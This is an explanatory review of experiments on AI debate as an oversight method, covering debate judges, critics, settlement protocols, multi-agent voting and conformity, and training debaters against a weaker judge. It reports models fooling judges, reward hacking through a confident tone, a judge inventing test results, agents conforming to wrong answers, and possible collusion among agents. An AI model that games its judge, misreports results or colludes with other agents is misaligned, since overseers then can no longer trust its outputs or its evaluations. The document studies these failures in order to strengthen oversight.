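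All four models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. But when Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more, even though the models won less often with them.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. Models from different companies learn from similar text and may well end up with similar moral opinions. The judge also picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior opinions played a substantial part.

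The result still affects how to interpret the experiments with assigned answers. If models argue less persuasively for answers they wouldn't give, this handicap may explain some of the true side's advantage. Kenton and colleagues raise a related concern that developers had already fine-tuned the models used as debaters to be honest, which may have weakened the side defending the wrong answer. Training a model to win debates could remove the handicap.

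Letting models choose their side doesn't guarantee that they defend what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone with the opposite view, the models often switched to the judge's side.

### Debates only where models disagree

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, also avoided assigning positions. They had four small vision-language models answer questions about images, and held debates only when two of them gave different answers. Each debater defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge was a text-only model that relied on the debate and a description of the image from each debater. It had about 32 billion parameters and the debaters had 7 billion, so its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the image.

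| Model | Accuracy alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Each row averages over all the disputes involving that model. The large gains for weaker models are limited evidence for debate, because adopting the stronger opponent's answer would also have improved their scores. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, is a better test. Debate raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, but consultancy raised it by nearly as much. When one debater was much better than the other, the judge's verdict could be worse than the better debater's own answer.

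Debate made the outcomes more informative. Most consultants persuaded the judge much more often than they were right, whereas in debates a model's share of wins roughly matched its accuracy. But the judge saw two descriptions of the image in a debate and only one in a consultancy, and Adhikari and Lapata didn't test a version without the second round. The gain could therefore come from the second description, the first statements or the replies. There was also no tool that could verify a description the way a quotation checker verifies a line of text.

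### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test of rebuttals between untrained models by removing the replies and keeping everything else the same. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer, so no information was hidden.

The experimenters used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell matches. Both tasks let the experimenters score verdicts automatically.

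A debate had three stages.

1. The proposer solved the problem.
2. The critic read the solution and stated whether it agreed, with its reasons.
3. Both models gave two further speeches, writing simultaneously in each round, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct.

The critic did not have to object, and the debate wasn't zero-sum. The instructions for the programming debates described a collaborative review that both participants could win if the solution was correct and the critic agreed. A critic that attacked a good solution would lose, so it had a reason to be accurate, whereas a debater in the original game only has a reason to beat the opponent.

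The main measure was macro-F1, which penalises a judge who defaults to one verdict. F1 combines two quantities. For correct answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score for incorrect answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts everything is 80% accurate, but has an F1 of 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge who catches 10 of the 20 incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 5 correct ones is 85% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.74. A small gain in accuracy can therefore come with a large gain in macro-F1.

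Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model debating and a weaker one judging. The gains below are in hundredths of macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Gain from critic's opening over answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 18.5 |
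| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 2.3 |

The gains are statistically significant for the first three pairs but not for the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points, so gains for the successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. Debate reduced the judge's error rate from 19.5% to 12.1% for the larger Qwen pair, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus.

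Most of this improvement came from the judge rejecting more bad answers. In consultancy, the proposer's defence made the judge more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong. Adding a critic cut wrongful acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points on the successful pairs and changed wrongful rejections by less than 3 points. If the verdicts were used as a training reward, wrongful acceptances would do more harm than wrongful rejections, because they would reward the model for flawed work.

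### Removing the replies

Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with versions in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. On the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in both versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and the small differences in macro-F1 weren't statistically significant.

The replies had more influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, making it more willing to accept solutions but no better at recognising good ones. They changed 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, while its error rate moved by only 0.2 percentage points.

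The shortened debates still included a direct objection, because the critic's opening replies to the proposer's solution. The experiment therefore shows that one direct objection was as good as a longer exchange, not that direct objections are useless. In Kenton and colleagues' one-round debates, by contrast, neither side had seen the other's argument.

In a preliminary test of double consultancy, two models independently defended their own solutions to the programming problems, and neither examined the other's. Adding the second consultant raised the judge's macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which wasn't statistically significant, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. These results suggest that the judge benefits from the critic's reading of the solution rather than from a second advocate.

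Some of the published transcripts suggest why the replies added so little. The critic sometimes stuck to a simple mistake after the proposer corrected it, even though a reply should settle that kind of dispute. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot one update to a variable, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing update, the critic repeated the same trace. In an ARC debate, the critic misread a 6 as a 7 and kept its objection after the proposer quoted the row again.

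The rules may have contributed, because neither participant could change its position during the debate, so a critic could not withdraw a mistaken objection. Debaters that could concede, or that had learned from losing similar debates, might use the later rounds better.

Stopping after the critic's opening is also much cheaper for a single verdict. When the proposer has already written a solution, Elasky and colleagues estimate that this costs $0.76 per ARC puzzle with the Opus models, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. With the Gemini models, the estimates are $0.13 and $0.49.

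### Does the judge check the objection?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of summarising it.

The first condition isn't the same as the critic being a stronger model. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including in the two pairs where debate failed. But in those pairs, the judge did about as well from the solution alone as the critic did. The critic's macro-F1 was slightly lower than the judge's for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair.

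To study the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning. A judge counted as checking if it did some work of its own, such as tracing the program, constructing a test case or deriving the rule of a puzzle. The figures below are the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
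|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The successful judges did their own checking with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked most of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Comparing two opinions seems to have replaced looking at the program.

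One programming problem is to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the higher minimum. The judge derived it again and built a three-node case that neither debater had tried. The smallest total in that case is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would have accepted 3.

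The gpt-oss judge also received a good objection in another debate. For an input of 0, the program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this input in its final speech, although it misstated what the program would print. Checking the program on 0 would have confirmed the error, but the judge didn't do this. Instead, it replied with a table of test results in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which didn't exist. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

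The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. On the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, as it would also be if the judge simply copied a more accurate critic. For gpt-oss, copying would not have lowered its scores, since judge and critic were about equally accurate, and its scores barely moved while its checking collapsed. Checking would matter much more if the critic tried to mislead the judge, but the critics here had no incentive to do so.

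The checking rates also depend on one model's labels for the transcripts, which no human reviewer has tested. The fall for gpt-oss is too large for sampling error to explain. The near-perfect rates for Opus 4.5 call for a little more caution, because the model that labeled the transcripts was also a Claude Opus model.

Telling a judge to reason for itself doesn't reliably produce useful checking. When Kenton and colleagues asked their judges to reason step by step before the verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspected that this led weak judges to ignore better reasoning from the debaters. Elasky and colleagues saw a strong judge make a similar mistake. Both debaters had accurately described a correct program, but the judge invented a bug that the preceding line of code prevented.

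### How much depends on the prompt and the judge

The invented bug led Elasky and colleagues to test a simpler prompt for the judge. They kept the same debates between Qwen3.5-122B models but removed the instructions to work through an example independently, treat the proposer's defence as biased, demand a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. They also tried a larger judge on these debates.

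| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores were almost the same every time, and debate's gain over consultancy shrank because consultancy scores rose. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge do unusually badly in consultancy. The critic helped the larger judge less because that judge could find more of the errors itself. Even so, judges did significantly better with the critic's opening than with the solution alone in all four combinations.

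With gpt-oss, however, the simpler prompt lowered scores in all formats, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form. Debate still gave no significant gain with this model. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the ARC tests with a simpler prompt.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and both ARC pairs succeeded, so it is hard to separate the effects of the task, the models' general ability and the two proposed conditions. The tasks were also unusually clean. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, judges accepted wrong answers 90% of the time, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame this on faulty problems and tests. One problem asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January, including both dates, but its test required nine entries instead of ten. A critic can truthfully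 predict that a sensible program will fail such a test, so more debate makes the scoring noisier. Elasky and colleagues ultimately want debate to help with questions about research plans or essays, which don't have reliable automatic tests.

These experiments also leave out the incentive that is supposed to make rebuttals valuable. In training, a proposer who expects a reply may learn not to make claims the critic can refute, so replies could improve the opening even if they rarely change a verdict. Elasky and colleagues say their results don't address this. In the training experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

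## Tests in which models try to settle the dispute between themselves

Models that must defend a fixed answer can't withdraw a mistaken claim, which may be one reason longer debates between them helped so little. In the settlement protocol of Jiang and colleagues, each model may instead adopt the other's answer, and the judge comes in only at the end. Settlement beat debate in most tests, but the judge contributed very little to the result.

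### Working through a disagreement

One example is a number puzzle. The solver has to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result from five values. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, from 3 + 3, but never found a way to reach 24 from it. In a debate with fixed positions, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o's best attempt, 3 × 7 + 3, uses only three of the four numbers. GPT-4o then repeated the calculation and claimed that it used all four. The settlement rules would have allowed GPT-4o to concede.

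In each turn of a settlement, the prompt tells a model to compare the two lines of reasoning and list every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, the model records whether its own argument, the other model's or neither is stronger. It then keeps or changes its answer, restates its reasoning in four to six steps, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.

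In the formal description, the judge receives the whole transcript, but the published prompt leaves out the list of conflicts and the models' original answers. It includes each model's latest answer and reasoning, the number of turns used, and whether the models agree. The judge may override an agreed answer but is instructed to rely on logical coherence rather than knowledge of the subject.

The test used 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The averages below cover both judges and all three benchmarks.

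| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Settlement | 56.5% | 67.6% |

Settlement beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, benchmark and pair, and eight of these gains were statistically significant. But debate was a weak baseline, averaging 49.2%. A judge choosing between the two advisers at random would average 50%, because exactly one of them was right on every question. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads two separate cases instead of an exchange where the models attack each other's arguments, beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations.

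Settlement was also slightly less accurate overall than always trusting the stronger adviser (62.1% versus 64.6%). The weaker adviser may have been deferring to the stronger one. To test this, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a balanced set of questions, on which each adviser was initially right about half the time. The ranges below give settlement's accuracy with the two judges.

| Advisers | GPQA | SuperGPQA | HLE |
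|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0–68.0% | 59.6–60.6% | 34.4–35.9% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 75.0–76.5% | 62.2–66.7% | 49.2–51.6% |

Deferring to one model would now give about 50%, so on GPQA and SuperGPQA the discussion helped the models settle on the right answer. On HLE it didn't help the second pair, and it led the first pair to the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. Discussion seems to help on questions that the models can nearly answer already, and to make results worse on some that are too hard for them.

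### Why the weakest judges gained most

Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well they did alone. Settlement beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. They left the other pair out of this analysis because the judges' abilities didn't differ significantly on its questions.

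Their explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to verify a consensus than to choose between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict. The claim about stronger judges is plausible, but the one about weak judges doesn't fit their other results, because the judges hardly verified anything. When GPT-4o and Claude were the advisers, GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly every answer they agreed on, although about 40% of those answers were wrong.

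A simpler explanation is that settlement takes the decision away from the judge. Settlement's accuracy with this pair was almost the same whichever small model judged (67.5% and 65.9% on GPQA, and 64.7% with both on SuperGPQA). Debate accuracy ranged more widely, from 50.0% to 63.9% on GPQA and from 52.0% to 68.3% on SuperGPQA. So the gap between the protocols depends mostly on how well the judge judges a debate. One of Jiang and colleagues' own theorems implies this, since it shows that the judge's ability hardly matters when the advisers nearly always agree.

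The ranking of judges is also unreliable. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini ranks below Gemma because it answered 31 of 126 questions correctly on its own and Gemma answered 33. Settlement's advantage over debate was 3.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 15.9 with Gemma, which contradicts the claim that the advantage is larger with weaker judges. The results on the other two benchmarks do fit that claim.

The judges also had much less to read after a settlement. A debate had five rounds of up to 150 words per side, while the settlement prompt contained two short lists of reasoning steps. Some of the weak judges' gain could come from the shorter text. A fair test would give them a debate summary as short as the settlement prompt.

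### Confidence doesn't show who is right

Another of the paper's theorems states that settlement beats debate for weak judges if the advisers are "reasonably calibrated", meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%. They scored each answer by the squared difference between this figure and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better.

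The models scored between 0.07 and 0.14 when they ended a turn with the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they ended it with the wrong one. A model that always reports high confidence would get similar scores, 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong, so the models were apparently confident most of the time, whether they were right or not. Weighting each model's scores by how often it took each action gives averages of 0.24 to 0.27, close to the 0.25 that a model would score by always answering "medium". Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that good calibration drives good settlements.

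The proof therefore does not support these experiments. It guarantees an accuracy of about 1 − 8β, where β is the calibration score, so the guarantee is better than chance only if β is below 0.0625. No model can score below 0.0625 on a scale that stops at 75%.

Models that argue to win have a similar problem. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate one another on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. In the last two rounds, each model had read all the earlier speeches but not its opponent's speech from the current round. After each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning and wrote down its reasons.

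| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| An identical model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical model, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| An identical model, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Only one side can win, so the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Two copies of one model are equally skilled, so each should bet 50% on itself before it knows how the debate will go. If the motion favors one side, the two bets should still average 50%. AI juries gave the side opposing the motion about 70% of the wins, so a copy on that side could reasonably bet 70%, but the other copy should then bet 30%.

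In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up betting 75 or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each model bets after writing its speech and before reading the opponent's, and both might have written a good one. Over many debates, differences in speech quality should cancel out, but the average bet was well above 50 and rose every round.

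The AI juries disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, so the experiment can't show which models misjudged particular debates. But the bets were too high whichever side won, so that finding doesn't depend on the verdicts. Telling the models to think explicitly about how the opponent could win reduced the rise in their bets over the debate to about three points.

Overconfidence doesn't always make models stubborn. When Jiang and colleagues had models try to settle their disputes, GPT-4o changed its answer 86% of the time, and about two in five of those changes were from right to wrong. The task and instructions differed, since one set of models had to win and the other had to reconsider.

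On questions of opinion, discussion may rarely change models' positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. In every configuration, the models' final choices matched their first ones in at least 92% of comparisons. How strongly models say they agree is therefore a poor guide to whether they have changed position.

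### Discussion followed by a vote

A separate line of research removes the judge. In the usual format, several models, often copies of one model, answer a question independently, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and take a majority vote. Du and colleagues proposed this format in 2023 and, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning.

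*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote taken before any discussion, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks.

| Model | One copy alone | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Copies that discussed a question did better than a single copy, but a plain vote did better still on average and used less compute. Extra rounds of discussion lowered accuracy. When every Qwen copy could read all the others' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

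Qwen's whole gap between the plain vote and the best form of discussion comes from one arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead even when arithmetic is excluded. Discussion therefore added nothing to the vote for either model, but it substantially lowered accuracy only on some benchmarks.

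Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Suppose every agent gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. An agent then reads five answers and adds one to the weight of each answer it sees. On average it sees three right answers and two wrong ones, which brings the weights to 9 and 6, so its chance of answering correctly is still 60%. Individual agents drift up or down, but their expected accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. A majority vote of five independent agents is right about 68% of the time.

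The model leaves out arguments, which are supposed to be the reason for discussion. Its agents only count answers, so a decisive refutation has the same effect as a bare assertion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues proved discussion can beat the vote under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if agents give more weight to confident peers and confident peers are more likely to be right. The settlement results suggest that the second condition often fails.

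### How often models give up a right answer

Models also change their answers when nobody disagrees with them, so experimenters have to separate the effect of peers from that of asking twice. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

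Without peers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the copies that kept their answer then, 1,466 had started out right, and 295 of these (20%) switched to a peer's wrong answer after seeing the others' answers. Another 1,811 had started out wrong. Of these, 920 had at least one peer with the right answer, and 349 of the 920 (38%) adopted it. Peers therefore corrected more errors than they caused, provided that at least one copy in the group was right.

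The reasoning helped less. In 487 cases, a copy of this model kept its answer when it saw only its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their arguments. The change was from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

Reading each other's reasoning did not make the copies' majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. The vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at the start, and on 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

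Hao and colleagues then set the number of correct peers themselves. A copy answered correctly 14.0% of the time with one correct peer out of four, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. Debate is supposed to be most useful when a lone dissenter has a good objection, but here the dissenter usually lost.

Smaller models give way more easily. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran discussions between ten copies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the worst configuration, copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. The final vote could also discard right answers that one of the copies had found, losing up to 32.3 percentage points. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy correct itself, and was never more accurate.

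Unanimous opposition is a harsher test, but larger sets of models have done better on it than these figures might suggest. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven supposed peers who all made the same mistake. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. Without that reasoning, the rate rose to 16.7% when a label put the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it put them in another.

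People are much less likely to conform when a single ally gives the right answer, but such an ally had little effect on the models. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's group and the correct ally didn't. This is a concern for any protocol that relies on one critic to break a false consensus, although the peers here gave answers without arguments.

Social pressure may not explain all of this. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer placed in the prompt with no speaker swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it came from one named speaker. Models that abandoned a right answer gave the new wrong one an average probability of 0.92, so a judge who asked how confident they were would learn little about whether they had been misled.

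Some results are more favourable. *Physics of Agents* (2026) found that majorities tended to move towards the right answer on factual questions, and that every model tested switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' protocol, telling a model to please its counterpart or to resist it hardly affected accuracy, and settlement produced the right answer to between 84 and 86 of the 126 GPQA questions in every version. How much discussion helps probably depends on how many agents start out right and whether the question lets them recognise a better argument.

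### What a judge can learn from an agreement

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when they have read each other's answers than when they reach it separately. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared the two conditions using groups of DeepSeek's chat model on a card-selection puzzle. When the agents couldn't see each other's messages, 26.3% of groups agreed on the right answer and 4.7% on a wrong one, so about 85% of agreements were right. When they could, about 54% agreed on the right answer and 32% on a wrong one, so only about 63% of agreements were right.

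Two models may also give the same wrong answer from the start. Jiang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't cover this case, because there is no dispute to settle. In ordinary use, these errors would pass without discussion.

In collusion, by contrast, the models would agree on something they know to be false. The settlement experiments assume this won't happen, and the conformity experiments don't measure it because their wrong answers came from honest mistakes or from the experimenters. There is some reason to worry that groups of agents will develop loyalties of their own. Soffer and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agents involved called themselves "the swarm" and put strong pressure on each other to conform.

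A judge could still check more than Jiang and colleagues' prompt allows. The models write their first answers independently, so the judge could compare them with the final answer to see which model changed position. The lists of conflicts should show what prompted the change. In the number puzzle, that would be the claim that 3 × 7 + 3 uses all four numbers, which even a weak judge can check by counting. If a model switched without such a reason, the judge could treat the question as unsettled and order a debate.

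The judge could also put the disputed point to a copy of either model that hasn't seen the discussion, an idea borrowed from cross-examination. This would help expose conformity, because the copy has no consensus to follow. It would be less effective against collusion, because a copy with the same goal might give the same false answer without coordinating.

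## Experiments that train models to debate

Training uses each verdict to update the model, so it increasingly argues in whatever way wins, whereas a model that is only prompted to debate learns nothing from winning or losing. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, but another strategy may win if the judge makes systematic errors.

Suppose a judge tends to accept wrong answers written in a very confident tone, which a model uses 2% of the time before training. This weakness hardly matters in an ordinary test. But if developers train the model on the judge's verdicts, the model gets extra reward whenever it uses that tone, and it may end up using it in every answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and either debater in a debate can do it.

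Training can also improve Alice's opening answer, an effect that tests with fixed debaters can't detect. Developers would normally keep only that answer, so its accuracy is the main thing to measure. The judge's accuracy matters because it affects what Alice learns.

### Early self-play on hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. They wrote that training debaters at Anthropic in 2023 had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

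Two copies of a small Llama 3 model argued for opposite answers in the hidden-story task. Each copy wrote an opening and one reply. During training, the model wrote alternative speeches for the same side and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

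Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to debate made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The debaters' replies to each other may explain little of debate's advantage, because double consultancy, which has no replies, closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant. Accuracy in double consultancy did not rise with the consultants' skill, though, so replies may matter more as debaters improve. Because the researchers assigned the sides, their experiment couldn't show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers.

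### Training against a weaker judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges outputs in place of the human raters used in RLHF. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, tests whether adding a critic makes the judge harder to hack.

The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which the team kept out of training. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge saw the full problem and solution.

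The team compared three debate-style protocols with training on the true answers.

| Protocol | What the model writes | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Alice's solution | The judge |
| With critique | Alice's solution, Bob's critique | The judge |
| With rebuttal | Alice's solution, Bob's critique, Alice's rebuttal | The judge |
| True answers | Alice's solution | A program that checks the final answer |

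Training on the true answers gives a rough upper limit for the other protocols, for which the team used the true answers only to measure results.

The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate, and each debater's reward is the share of verdicts in their favour. If six favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. In the protocol with a rebuttal, Alice's solution and rebuttal get the same reward.

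One model plays both roles, and in each role it can reason where neither the opponent nor the judge can see. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random and samples several versions of it, all following the same earlier speeches. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict and reinforces the versions that did best. About half of the training in the critique protocol is therefore on Bob's turns. The team also limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further they ran over.

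### Measuring whether the judge still works

Alice's reward can rise because she is solving more problems or because she is fooling the judge. To tell these apart, the DeepMind team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It uses four counts: right answers the judge accepts (TP), wrong answers it rejects (TN), wrong answers it accepts (FP) and right answers it rejects (FN).

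MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. To see why the team preferred this score to plain accuracy, suppose that 75 of Alice's 100 answers are right both before and after she learns to fool the judge.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
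|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.47 |
| After | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.97 | 76% | 0.17 |

The judge now accepts nearly everything. Its accuracy has dropped by only four points because most of the answers are right, but its MCC has dropped by almost two thirds. MCC also falls if the judge becomes too harsh, so a drop in MCC can be a sign of hacking by Bob too.

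### What the critic changed

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Her accuracy on the validation problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Solution only | 72.6% |
| With critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

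Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solution-only protocol and training on true answers. The gain was only 2.1 percentage points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. The team calculates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The stability is more useful than the higher peak. The team found each run's peak by checking Alice's answers against the true ones. A developer without true answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop. But debate needed more training to reach its peak, partly because the team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable.

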